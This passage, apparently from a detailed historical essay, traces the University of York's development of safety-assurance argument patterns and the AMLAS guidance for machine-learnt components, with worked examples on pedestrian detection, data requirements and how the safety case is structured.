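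York already had much of the missing material in the survey of the machine learning lifecycle. The SAFECOMP paper cites the 2017 driving paper but not the survey, so the two lines of work seem to have been largely separate in 2019, even though they shared a funder and an author, Colin Paterson.

The SAFECOMP pattern has a single claim about the finished model's performance. The data and the learning process appear only in confidence arguments attached to that claim, so the pattern does not divide the safety argument by stages of development either.

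## Joining the argument to a development process, 2020

York's argument pattern and the survey's lifecycle first appeared together on 7 February 2020 at SafeAI, a workshop in New York. Picardi and colleagues revised the 2019 pattern and added a development process to generate the evidence the pattern requires. Four of the five authors had written the earlier pattern, and the fifth, Radu Calinescu, had co-written the survey.

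### From performance to requirements

The main claim in the 2019 pattern was about performance, such as matching human experts. In the new version, the main claim is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating environment. An ML safety requirement is a system safety requirement translated into terms that developers can train and test a model against. Picardi and colleagues add that general evidence of good performance isn't enough, because tests have to show the model meets these particular requirements.

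In an eye clinic, before anyone compares the model with a specialist, someone would have to decide how many urgent cases it may miss. A model that outperforms every specialist on average could still miss too many. One that does slightly worse might be good enough if a clinician checks every scan.

Burton and colleagues, including Hawkins and Habli, had already used a similar main claim for a car's pedestrian detector in 2019. The idea may therefore come partly from that work, although Picardi and colleagues describe their pattern as a refinement of the medical one.

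The pattern covers a single component. Its main claim, which is about the model, is one of four that support a broader claim that the component's contribution to the safety of the whole system is "acceptably managed". The other three are that engineers have integrated the component safely, that they monitor it in operation, and that they control its updates. The paper develops only the claim about the model.

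### Six claim points

The new pattern has six assurance claim points, one more than the 2019 pattern:

| Claim point | What developers have to justify | Change from the 2019 pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The ML safety requirements | Replaces the benchmark |
| 2 | The description of the operating environment | Kept |
| 3 | The model | Kept |
| 4 and 5 | The development data and the test data | Kept |
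| 6 | The verification results | Added; Burton and colleagues had a similar one |

At the first point, developers must show that the ML safety requirements are complete and unambiguous and that they maintain the intent of the system's requirements. Picardi and colleagues cite York's 2013 work on software safety for the need to maintain intent. The citation is direct evidence that they applied the second principle of software safety to machine learning, but not that they modelled the stages of their process on the tiers of the 2013 argument.

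### A general pattern for confidence

All six confidence arguments can use the same pattern. Its main claim is "{Activities} ensure {Desiderata} for {Artefact}", where the artefact might be a data set or a model. Developers argue for each of the survey's desiderata in turn, showing which activities achieved it. With this pattern, evidence that the training data are balanced has a definite place in the argument.

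The paper works the pattern out for the model. The activities are choosing a type of model, training it, choosing its hyperparameters and transfer learning. Ten claims support the three desiderata:

- **Performant:** the training process and the choice of hyperparameters give the required performance, the model meets its performance metrics, and those metrics suit the ML requirement.
- **Robust:** the training process makes the model robust enough, augmented data have improved its robustness, and developers have identified real situations where it is not robust.
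- **Interpretable:** the interpretability requirements are correct, the model meets them, and the training process makes the model transparent enough.

The claim about metrics is especially useful because it requires someone to justify the choice of measure. Otherwise, a developer can report an excellent score on the wrong one.

Only one of the ten claims has any evidence attached, a report on the model's performance. Some of the others would be hard to support. For example, developers can describe how they trained a model, but they would also need test results to show that it is robust. The pattern also has two claim points of its own, 7 and 8, which the text doesn't discuss. If each needs another confidence argument, developers still have to decide where to stop.

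### Five stages and two teams

Picardi and colleagues based their process on existing practice, which they had discussed with experts at organisations developing learnt components for safety-related tasks. They then added the activities and documents that a safety argument needs. The process has five stages, the survey's four with a requirements stage in front:

| Stage | Development work | Assurance work |
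| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements elicitation | Derive the ML safety requirements | Check them against the system's requirements |
| Data management | Collect data for training and internal tests | Examine those data and collect a separate verification set |
| Model learning | Train and test models, and keep a development log | Examine the tests and the log |
| Model verification | | Evaluate the finished model independently |
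| Model deployment | Install the model in the target system | Assure the deployment and add the argument to the system's safety case |

The process diagram has four lanes, two for these activities and two for the documents, data and models they produce. The assurance team works alongside the developers and completes a confidence argument at each stage, so the safety case develops along with the model. The two sets of lanes reflect a "preference" for independence between the teams.

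The assurance team does not give the developers the verification data until they have published a final model. If developers try 100 versions of a model on the same test set and keep the best, part of its score is luck, and the test set is no longer independent. The retinal study's test of the tissue maps had this problem. The assurance team also looks for rare and difficult cases on which the model might fail, whereas developers mostly want data that help it learn.

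The process allows repeated cycles, but the paper doesn't explain what the assurance team should reveal when a model fails verification. The developers need to know what went wrong. However, if they learn that the model missed people with umbrellas, they can add pictures of such people to the training data, and the same verification set becomes a weaker test of the next version. The team would then need new data, which could be expensive.

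In the development log, developers record each change to the training, the problem it was meant to solve and the reason for choosing it. An entry might record that the team reduced overfitting with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. New team members can use the log to learn from failed experiments, and assessors can use it to see whether the developers dealt with known problems. Picardi and colleagues note that software developers commonly keep a record of changes, but that most machine learning projects lack one.

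For verification, the assurance team first writes its own tests from the requirements, which can expose ambiguities and unstated assumptions. It then tests the model on the withheld data and may also use formal methods. Picardi and colleagues call formal proofs "irrefutable evidence", but they note that such proofs are hard to relate to real conditions, a difficulty also described in the survey.

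### Following one requirement to its evidence

One of the paper's examples concerns a camera with a scratched lens:

1. **Original requirement:** small scratches should not "overly impact" the accuracy of the classification.
2. **Desideratum:** the model is robust.
3. **ML requirement:** with a scratch of no more than 1 mm on the lens, accuracy is at least 0.98.
4. **Evidence:** the developers added synthetic scratches to the training pictures. For the test data, they scratched a real lens in a laboratory and took pictures through it.

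The third step makes a vague aim specific enough to test. Training on synthetic scratches and testing on real ones is also sensible, because a model that had learnt to cope only with synthetic scratches would probably do worse in the test.

But the paper doesn't explain why 1 mm is the right size or 0.98 the right accuracy, and it doesn't name a hazard. A scratch stays in the same part of every picture, so if it covers a distant pedestrian, the model may miss the same person many times in a row. An average accuracy can hide these repeated misses, which are the most dangerous effect of a scratch. A better requirement would also limit consecutive misses.

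In another example, the developers must use a cost function that penalises mistaking an adult for a tree more than mistaking an adult for a child, because the first mistake is worse. This partly fills a gap in the survey, whose desiderata didn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones.

### What remained open in February 2020

Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that deriving the ML requirements was still an open challenge. They wanted developers to start from a rigorous analysis of hazards and risks that considered how critical and novel the application is and how much autonomy the system has. The challenge mattered more than in 2019 because the main claim now depended on those requirements.

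They also named the wider architecture as a subject for further work. A different scanner could greatly change a diagnostic model's performance, and a model's requirements depend on whether the system has a backup.

Deployment also needed more research, and they expected to devote much of their future work to it. They did not expect safety-critical systems to use on-line learning for the time being, although the programme's 2018 plans had included systems that learn in operation.

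Evaluation was still under way with industrial partners in healthcare, car-making and manufacturing, so the paper has no results from a completed project. Each of its examples is only a few lines long.

### A pedestrian crossing

Seven months later, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof et al., 2020) applied part of the process to a more detailed case. Lydia Gauerhof and Yuki Hagiwara worked at Bosch, and Gauerhof was also affiliated with York. Their co-authors were Hawkins, Picardi, Paterson and Habli.

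They started with a requirement for the whole car, that it "shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing". This would apply whether or not the car used machine learning. They limited the case to British roads in daylight, in variable weather, and assumed that people cross only at the crossing. The car's stereo camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the object detector draws a box around each pedestrian in them.

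From this they derived five requirements for the detector. Most of the results they could report were incomplete:

| Requirement for the detector | Reason given | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 50 metres, identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct position | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably | Miss rates by height in the picture, not by distance |
| Miss no object in more than one in five frames | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores single-frame changes | Not tested; the team had no suitable pipeline |
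| Place people within 50 cm of their true position | This leaves a sufficient safety margin | None reported |
| Perform as required throughout the intended operating conditions | Outside them, the car changes to a fail-safe or manual mode | Too few locations and conditions to judge |
| Perform as required despite defined faults in other components | Parts such as lenses wear out | Not tested; there were no data from worn cameras |

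The first two requirements deserve a closer look, because their reasons don't quite produce their numbers.

Gauerhof and colleagues give a distance of 50 metres for a car braking from 60 km/h, assuming that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces its speed by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds and travel only 25 metres, because its average speed while braking is 30 km/h. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't brake. The 50-metre figure is still reasonable, because gentler braking of 10 km/h per second would require that distance, but an assessor who checked the derivation would have to send it back.

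The requirement allows misses in up to one frame in five. Five frames take a sixth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels nearly three metres. An isolated miss does little harm if the next component ignores single-frame changes. However, the requirement doesn't specify whether two misses in a row are acceptable when the next eight frames are correct, and the reason given covers only single misses.

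### Fourteen requirements for the data

Gauerhof and colleagues then used the survey's desiderata to derive 14 requirements for the data. To be relevant, the images must show types of crossings and pedestrians found in Britain, and must come from a camera similar to the vehicle's and in a similar position. To be complete, they must include a wide enough range of weather, people, distances, partial views and system faults. The other requirements cover the accuracy of labels and the balance of classes and features.

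Some of these follow directly from the detector's requirements. For example, the label for each pedestrian must be a box around the whole body. If the box left out an arm, a model could appear to meet the 50 cm limit while breaching it. The box must also be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension, because a larger box would mark free road as occupied.

This limit on box size doesn't guarantee an accurate position, though. For a person 1.7 metres tall, a 10% error in height is only 17 cm in the plane of the picture. But if a system estimated distance from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would place a person 50 metres away about 4.5 metres too close. A stereo camera can measure distance another way, but the paper doesn't connect that measurement to the labels.

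The team compared these requirements with an existing data set, the *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* from York University in Toronto, which is separate from the University of York. JAAD has 346 short clips from North America and Eastern Europe, with a total of 82,032 frames. Gauerhof and colleagues report about 82,000 images for each of 25 videos of crossings, which seems to be a mistake.

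They judged only two of the 14 requirements clearly satisfied, those on the camera's format and position. The judgement on format is doubtful because they based it on the camera's resolution, although they had warned that lenses also differ in distortion and colour errors. They also noted elsewhere that JAAD's makers had used consumer cameras.

The other checks showed that the data had no British pelican crossings. The team also found no umbrellas, running pedestrians or people with disabilities, and criticised the lack of ethnic diversity. The data lacked fog, which was part of the intended operating conditions. The team had too little information about the labelling process to tell whether the boxes were accurate. Most seriously for this case, most pedestrians were very close to the car, so the data were unsuitable for a requirement about people 50 metres away.

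Gauerhof and colleagues had expected a public data set to fall short. The exercise was still useful because a developer could turn most of these findings into a list of pictures to collect, which a general instruction to use "representative" data wouldn't have produced.

### The model and its miss rates

The team trained a neural network on JAAD, using a compact design called SqueezeNet to classify objects and a second network to locate them. They evaluated it by its log-average miss rate, a common metric for pedestrian detectors.

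A detector reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold *c*. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more false detections. Testers therefore choose nine thresholds, which correspond to between 0.01 and 1 false detection per picture, and take a geometric mean of the miss rates MR(*c*):

LAMR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln MR(*c*)]

The score was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. It varied greatly with their height and with how much of them was hidden:

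| Height in the picture (pixels) | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

These figures can't show whether the detector meets the limit of one miss in five frames. The score averages over many people and nine thresholds, while a car would probably use one threshold and follow each person from frame to frame.

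The paper also doesn't convert 50 metres into pixels. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculated that a pedestrian 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall in another set of street pictures. At 50 metres, the same person would be about 84 pixels tall. JAAD's cameras were different, but pedestrians at the required 50 metres would probably be among the smaller figures, which the detector was worst at detecting.

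The miss rate rose again for the tallest people in the images, at 400–600 pixels, who are probably the closest to the car. Feifel and colleagues argue that missing a person directly in front of the car matters more than missing one in a distant crowd, and that the usual way of choosing test cases can leave out some of the people in most danger.

They calculated the 22 metres with an explicit formula for emergency braking at 30 km/h, assuming a slippery road, 0.4 seconds of processing time and some extra distance. At 60 km/h, the same formula gives about 61 metres. The 50-metre requirement could therefore be too short on a very slippery road, although Gauerhof and colleagues had assumed a damp one.

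The results for snow show another difficulty. For fully visible people 50–75 pixels tall, the miss rate was 39.30% in snow, lower than the 46.78% overall, though snow is unlikely to make people easier to see. According to the paper, the snow was lying on the ground, not falling, and most of the videos came from one place. The difference may reflect which clips happened to contain snow.

In February, Picardi and colleagues described laboratory tests with a scratched lens as evidence. In September, the team also could not assess the requirement on lens wear, because it had neither a set of test pictures from worn cameras nor a validated simulation of wear.

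Later studies support the demand for varied data. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a detector that missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians but 3% of visible ones, though the study used different data and a different measure. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several detectors were more likely to miss people standing with their legs together, as people often do while waiting to cross. A test set with only walking pedestrians would not reveal that weakness.

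### From a system requirement to a number

Gauerhof and colleagues showed that engineers can trace a requirement for the whole car down to the labels on individual pictures. This went well beyond the short examples in February. They did not show that their numbers were sufficient for safety, and the process still had no general method for choosing such numbers. They left verification and deployment for later work, and suggested writing the requirements as formal contracts so that software could check the steps between them.

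Hawkins and colleagues reused the 50-metre requirement and the 10% limit as examples in AMLAS. The 10% limit had previously applied to the labels in the data, but they applied it to the model's output.

The York team later described the derivation in more detail. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues propose starting with the number of signs that a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles. Engineers use this figure and the number of signs the car will meet to work out an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then consider how many frames the car captures of each sign and how its software combines the detections. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, though the paper doesn't show the arithmetic.

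Two other requirements limit false detections to less than 1% in each frame and position errors to 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with one target for the model, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score accounts for missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes.

The proposed justification for the target is to show that a box bad enough to miss it also breaches the limit on position. The safety argument needs the reverse, that a model which breaches the limit on position also misses the target. Otherwise a model could reach the target of 0.90 and still put stop signs in the wrong place.

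## The first version of AMLAS, February 2021

York released version 1 of AMLAS five months after the pedestrian-crossing study. Hawkins and colleagues combined York's argument patterns and development process in one guide. They also added a new first stage and wrote the argument for deployment that the 2020 process had left for later.

The guide is free, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and share it, even commercially, as long as they credit the authors and don't distribute an altered version. A standards body, for example, would need permission to publish an adaptation.

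### Six stages and 34 artefacts

AMLAS has six stages, which contain 17 numbered activities:

1. **Scoping (activities 1–2):** engineers work out which safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. **Requirements (3–5):** they translate these into requirements for a model and check the translation.
3. **Data management (6–9):** they write requirements for the data, produce three data sets and check them.
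4. **Model learning (10–12):** they train candidate models, test them and select one.
5. **Model verification (13–14):** people sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers haven't seen, prove properties of it, or both.
6. **Model deployment (15–17):** engineers install the model, test the system that contains it and prepare for wrong outputs.

The last activity in every stage is to instantiate an argument pattern. The six completed arguments together form the component's safety case.

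Each document, data set or model that an activity uses or produces has a letter, from A to HH. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system, gives the total as 34 "safety evidence artifacts", though not all of them are evidence. Six are York's blank argument patterns, and five are inputs from outside the process, such as the system's safety requirements. The team produces the other 23, including the six completed arguments.

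The letters also appear in the argument diagrams, so engineers can see which document belongs in which blank. A team that revises the ML safety requirements halfway through the project, for example, can look for every activity that uses their letter, H.

Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for required elements, as standards do. For example, teams "shall" carry out at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement, but testing cases known to be difficult is only a "should". Forty notes and 52 examples clarify the text without adding requirements. The title page describes the whole document as guidance only, so the "shall" statements bind only those who claim to follow AMLAS.

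The guide focuses on offline supervised learning, particularly for classification. Its authors considered this the main use of machine learning in autonomous systems at the time. They thought developers using other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, might still benefit from the material on requirements and data.

None of the examples follows one component through all six stages, and the guide doesn't show a completed pattern. The description of activity 17, which should produce the deployment argument, mistakenly repeats the description of activity 14 and so refers to the verification argument. Kelly and McDermid had warned in the 1990s about this kind of error in safety cases.

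### The source of each stage

The AMLAS authors and their programme have confirmed two of its main sources. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the 2019 survey of the machine learning lifecycle "provided the initial basis" for AMLAS. The programme wrote in the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) that Colin Paterson's talk in New York in February 2020 was the first presentation of the AMLAS process. The University of York's *SafeAI 2020 AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* shows that the talk had the same title as the paper by Picardi and colleagues.

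The 2019 argument pattern for medical diagnosis is not among the guide's 69 references. It seems to have reached AMLAS through the 2020 paper, which refined it.

A comparison of the documents suggests this line of descent:

| Stage | 2019 survey | 2019 pattern | 2020 process | New in AMLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Nothing specific | The environment and the rest of the system as context | System safety requirements and a description of the environment as inputs | The stage itself, and assumption A1.1 |
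| Requirements | Performance and robustness as properties of a model | A main claim about the model | The stage, and a main claim about ML safety requirements | A claim in the main argument that these requirements are valid |
| Data management | Four desiderata, and methods of collecting and preparing data | One data pattern for several data sets | Verification data that developers can't see | A report justifying the data requirements, and a log of how the team produced the data |
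| Model learning | Choice of model type and hyperparameters | Reasons for the model's type, settings and training | The development log | Limits such as cost and computing power as context |
| Model verification | Testing and formal verification | Test results as evidence | Independence from the developers | A separate argument for each requirement |
| Model deployment | Integration, monitoring and tolerance of wrong outputs | Nothing specific | Undeveloped claims about integration, monitoring and updates | A worked-out argument, and a log of expected errors |

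The 2020 pedestrian-crossing study is a further source. Its authors had already written explicit requirements for data, and AMLAS made this a regular activity.

The scoping stage may have been a late addition. In one passage, Hawkins and colleagues refer to model development as stage 3 and verification as stage 4, although these are stages 4 and 5 in the published guide. In another, they place testing of the integrated component in stage 5 instead of stage 6. All three numbers would be correct in the five-stage process of 2020. The most likely explanation is that they added scoping to the start of an existing draft and missed a few references, though the wrong numbers could also be ordinary mistakes.

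### From one confidence pattern to specific patterns

In 2020, developers were to use one general confidence pattern and supply the activities, desiderata and artefact themselves. This was flexible, but two teams filling in the pattern for their training data could produce arguments with little in common.

AMLAS has a specific pattern for each stage, with most of the claims already written. The one for data begins with the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it:

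- **The data requirements are sufficient.** Data that meet them must make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. The evidence is the report justifying the data requirements.
- **The data meet those requirements.** There is one sub-claim each for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and the evidence is the results of checking the data.

This is much easier to follow and review. An assessor who finds no evidence under "accuracy" knows that something is missing. The guide uses a study of retinal images to show how much accuracy can matter. When the researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three specialists with labels the specialists had agreed on through adjudication, the same model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms.

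The claim that the data requirements are sufficient is the hardest to support, because the most convincing evidence that the data make a good model possible would be a trained model that performs well, and none exists at this stage. Hawkins and colleagues suggest supporting the claim with expert review and statistical analysis.

Completeness is difficult in practice because there are so many combinations of conditions to cover. If the developers of a classifier for 43 types of road sign distinguish seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. To have 100 pictures of each, they would need almost 1.7 million pictures. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so developers have to find the gaps and explain why they don't matter.

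The pattern for model learning uses the survey less than the 2020 pattern did. Developers no longer argue that the model is performant, robust and interpretable, but that its type, parameters and development process are appropriate and that it passes the internal tests. Performance and robustness moved to the requirements stage, where each must have at least one requirement, while interpretability needs one only if it affects safety.

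The new patterns also changed the role of the assurance claim points. Only two of the six from 2020 remain:

| Claim point in 2020 | What replaced it in AMLAS |
| --- | --- |
| ML safety requirements | A claim in the main argument, supported by the results of validation |
| Operating environment | Context without a claim point |
| Model | A claim point, which the model learning pattern supports |
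| Development data and test data (two points) | One claim point, which the data pattern supports |
| Verification results | Claims in the verification pattern about independence and the test data |

The arguments about data and learning are therefore still confidence arguments, attached to the side of the main argument. The validity of the requirements gained the most prominence from the change, because it is now one of the two claims directly below the claim that the model satisfies the allocated requirements.

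### How scoping joins two safety cases

Scoping starts from four documents: the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system's environment, the system's architecture, and the machine learning component's role and interfaces. Engineers use them to work out the allocated safety requirements, which are the ones the component has to meet. They take into account any backup that doesn't use machine learning and any person who checks the component's output, because either can reduce what the component has to achieve.

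An allocated requirement doesn't refer to any learning technique or measure of accuracy. Conventional software could in principle meet the guide's example, the 50-metre pedestrian-crossing requirement. Engineers express it in terms of bounding boxes and pixels only in the second stage.

They then fill in the scoping pattern, which has these parts:

- **Claim G1.1:** the component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment.
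- **Context:** the descriptions of the environment, the system and the component, and the allocated requirements.
- **Assumption A1.1:** the system safety process has identified the requirements allocated to the component.
- **Strategy S1.1:** argue over the component's development and its deployment.

G1.1 is the top claim of the component's safety case, and engineers can use it as a supporting claim in the safety case for the whole system. A car with three learnt components would need three such claims, along with arguments about its brakes, its conventional software and how all of these interact.

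The development branch leads to the requirements pattern, in which engineers argue that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated safety requirements and that the model satisfies them. The verification pattern develops the second claim separately for each ML safety requirement, and the data and learning patterns support the two claim points.

The deployment branch leads to the pattern for the sixth stage. A model can pass every test on a powerful computer and still be too slow on the car's computer. An allocated requirement with a time limit therefore needs tests of the component on its real hardware, which the development branch can't provide.

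AMLAS includes integration and monitoring, which the 2020 paper had left undeveloped, in the component's own safety case. Its top claim is also easier to check than the 2020 claim that the component's contribution is "acceptably managed", because an assessor can go through the allocated requirements one at a time.

### Assumption A1.1

GSN allows authors to state an assumption without evidence. Assumption A1.1 uses the word "identified", but the accompanying text makes clear that the requirements must also be correct. Hawkins and colleagues consider it important to show this, but they assign the task to the system safety process, outside the component's argument.

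Suppose a hospital uses a learnt component for cancer screening, and the system may miss no more than five in every 1,000 patients who have cancer. A clinician also reads each scan, and engineers expect the clinician to catch 90% of the cancers that the component misses. They allow the component to miss 5% of cancers, since 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

The component meets this requirement in every test, so G1.1 is true. But the clinician gradually comes to trust the machine and catches only half of its misses. The hospital now misses 2.5% of cancers, five times the limit. The mistake was in the allocation, and the component's safety case would not reveal it.

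In a note on allocation, the guide warns engineers about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. One of its examples is a cancer screening system whose requirements depend on how closely a clinician checks its output. But the guide's notes and examples don't add requirements.

A1.1 also fits awkwardly with its own stage. It attributes the work of determining the allocated requirements to the system safety process, but the team using the guide does at least part of that work in activity 1 of AMLAS. The second stage includes an activity for validating the ML safety requirements, by expert review or simulation, and the third includes one for validating the data, but scoping has no validation activity. A team could therefore allocate the requirements badly, follow every later instruction and still finish with a complete argument.

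Hawkins and colleagues address this by referring to the system's safety case, which "should" contain a full argument and evidence for the requirements. Under their convention, "should" is weaker than "shall". They could hardly have required more without extending the guide to the whole system, but a reader who sees only the component's safety case has to accept the allocation without being able to check it.

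They do require the team to send some information back to the system's engineers. In the second stage, the team "shall" analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report them to the system safety process, which may lead to a hazard being reassessed. In the hospital example, if an analysis showed that the component mostly misses faint tumours, which clinicians also tend to miss, the engineers would have to reconsider the 90% figure.

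The diagram has no confidence arguments for the descriptions that serve as context either. Paterson and colleagues later explained that such arguments may be appropriate, but they had left them out to keep the pattern clear.

### The argument for deployment

For the integration half of the deployment argument, engineers run the system through a set of operating scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. They must justify their choice of scenarios. If they use a simulator, they must also show that it represents the real system well enough, which can be difficult because simulators often handle sensor noise badly.

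The other half concerns operation. Engineers use the earlier test results to predict how the model will go wrong and record the predictions in an "erroneous behaviour log". They then argue that the system will detect these errors, as well as bad inputs and broken assumptions, and respond acceptably.

One example is a pedestrian detector that can't be right in every frame but is required to be right in 80% of them. The car takes the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Errors in consecutive frames are often related, though, so the real figure may well be lower.

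In another example, a car's detector should be used only in daylight, so the car gives control to a human driver when the light fades. An engineer who copies this example would have to deal with the handover problem and need evidence about drivers as well as light sensors.

The argument still has gaps. The pattern includes a claim that the component's behaviour in service continues to satisfy the requirements, but nothing to support it, and Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to the Body of Knowledge. The pattern has no counterpart to the 2020 claim about updates, although teams must repeat the whole stage for every update. The claims about detecting and handling errors concern the design of the surrounding system, so a team that supplies only the component would need other engineers' help to support them. The authors had reworked this stage by 2025.

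### The reviewers

Twelve people, whom the guide describes as visiting fellows of the programme and colleagues, commented on a draft:

- **Defence:** Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).
- **Cars:** Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch, Jelena Frtunikj of the self-driving car company Argo AI, and Roger Rivett, who had retired from Jaguar Land Rover.
- **Healthcare:** Sean White of NHS Digital, which ran information technology for the health service in England.
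- **Research:** Simon Burton of Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, Farah Magrabi of Macquarie University in Australia, and Simos Gerasimou and Mike Parsons of York.
- **Other companies:** Simon Smith of CACI and Mark Sujan of Human Factors Everywhere.

York seems to have had two kinds of user in mind, judging by the twelve's employers. Bosch and Argo AI developed learnt components or the vehicles that contain them, while Dstl and NHS Digital were more likely to advise on or assess other organisations' systems. This fits the stated audience of safety engineers, machine learning developers and "other stakeholders who require assurance". None of the twelve listed an aircraft manufacturer, a railway or a shipping company as an employer, although the guide cites an aviation standard.

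The review was not independent. Ashmore had co-written the survey, Burton and Gauerhof had written papers with the AMLAS authors, and White was on the programme's 2018 team list. Two others worked at York. These reviewers would have understood the method well and could point out practical problems, but were less likely to question its basic design. The guide doesn't record what they recommended.

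### Publication and launch

York announced the guide on 4 February 2021, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv the same month. In the announcement, Hawkins said the team had not found a clear and detailed assurance process to accompany machine learning development.

The authors presented version 1 as unfinished. They planned to validate the process "in the coming months" on case studies in different fields and to add the details to the document. They also asked readers to try AMLAS on their own systems and report back. So at its release, earlier research and expert comments supported the guide, but it had no results from a completed project.

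A press launch followed 13 months later, on 14 March 2022. The University of York's press release *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (2022) called AMLAS the "first standardised procedure" for helping to assure the safety of products that use machine learning. "Standardised" was too strong, because AMLAS was one university's guidance and the release doesn't mention any standards body that had adopted it.

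The same press release reported that engineers had already used AMLAS in transport and healthcare. In one project, the programme was working with NHS Digital, the British Standards Institution and Human Factors Everywhere on resources to help manufacturers of healthcare tools that use machine learning meet regulatory requirements. Two of the three partners had staff among the reviewers of the 2021 draft. A report in the trade magazine The Engineer, *AMLAS strengthen safety case of ML for autonomous systems*, repeated York's statements almost word for word and added no independent evidence of how well the method worked.

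## Why the method covers one component and argues in stages

AMLAS covers only one machine-learnt component and divides the safety argument by stage of development. These two design choices don't depend on each other. York's 2019 pattern for medical diagnosis also covered a single model, but it had one main claim about performance and no stages. Someone could also write a staged argument for a whole car.

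Hawkins and colleagues never published a comparison of their design with the alternatives. York's papers give some reasons for each choice, but other reasons are only inferences from the documents' contents and publication dates.

### Reasons for covering one component

The clearest stated reason is that safety depends on context. Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety from performance and reliability because a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. If a full unit starts admitting only the sickest patients, the predictions may become misleading even though the model is unchanged.

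Hawkins and colleagues use this point to restrict what developers can claim about one component, though it also seems like a reason to assure the whole system. Under AMLAS, developers can claim only that a pedestrian detector meets the requirements allocated to it in a system and environment they have described, not that it is safe in general. Hawkins and colleagues call AMLAS "a whole system approach". That is true of its inputs, which come from an analysis of the whole system, but developers don't examine that analysis in the AMLAS argument.

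They also state that engineers should use AMLAS alongside other standards, and mention ARP4754A for aircraft systems, ISO/PAS 21448 for cars and CONSORT-AI for reports of clinical trials. They expect domain experts or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk. They present the need for other standards as a consequence of the limited scope, not the reason for it.

Three further reasons are inferences:

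- **System safety already had its own methods.** York's researchers believed that established methods for conventional software did not work for learnt components. They had less need to replace the methods for analysing a whole aircraft or car. This fits the list of companion standards well.
- **The method had to serve many industries.** Picardi and colleagues called the principles behind their patterns and process "domain independent". A tumour detector and a road-sign detector both need training data and tests, whereas a hospital and a motorway have little in common. But York later published a method for whole autonomous systems that is also meant for any industry, so generality didn't require a limit to one component.
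- **The team already had material on components.** The 2019 survey had excluded the assurance of the overall system as too large a subject, and the argument patterns of 2019 and 2020 concerned a single model. By 2021, a component method was the one York was closest to finishing.

The first and third seem more convincing than the second, and they are compatible.

### Reasons for arguing in stages

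In York's fuller explanation of the stages, Picardi and colleagues wrote that argument patterns alone don't specify the documents a team must produce or the work needed to produce them. In one of their examples, a component must identify medical conditions from scans taken in British hospitals. Developers following a pattern may have to claim that their data are complete. In the data management stage, they must turn this claim into a requirement, here to collect data from all four models of MRI scanner in use, and then check that the training set contains scans from each.

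They also pointed out that the evidence arises at different times. Each stage contributes documents and data, so the team can build the safety case "incrementally". Some evidence is hard to recover afterwards. For example, a year later a developer may not remember why the team rejected a model.

Another stated reason is that assessors need to know how developers made the model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Implementing requirements using ML*, wrote that assurance of any engineering product depends on understanding the process behind it. Hawkins and colleagues applied this to the argument. They accepted that verification shows whether a model meets its requirements, but still wanted assurance about the development process, as for conventional software. Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, and a record of the process can reveal weaknesses that the sample missed. In one of their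 examples, the log records that training stopped once the loss had barely changed for ten iterations, to avoid overfitting, and an assessor can judge whether that rule was sensible.

Developers also have to trace failures back to their source. A programmer who notices a bug in ordinary software can usually find the faulty lines, but Hawkins and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how to change a learnt model. In one example, a model is less accurate than expected, and the developers find that it fails more often on pictures taken in bright sunlight. They may need to go back to data management and collect more pictures of that kind. If no candidate model can pass the internal tests, the team "shall" return to the data, the requirements or both.

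Paterson and colleagues gave the most direct explanation in 2025. They wrote that machine learning has stages and activities that conventional software development lacks, and that "for that reason" its assurance needs methods that consider these stages explicitly. This is good evidence of their view, but they published it four years after AMLAS.

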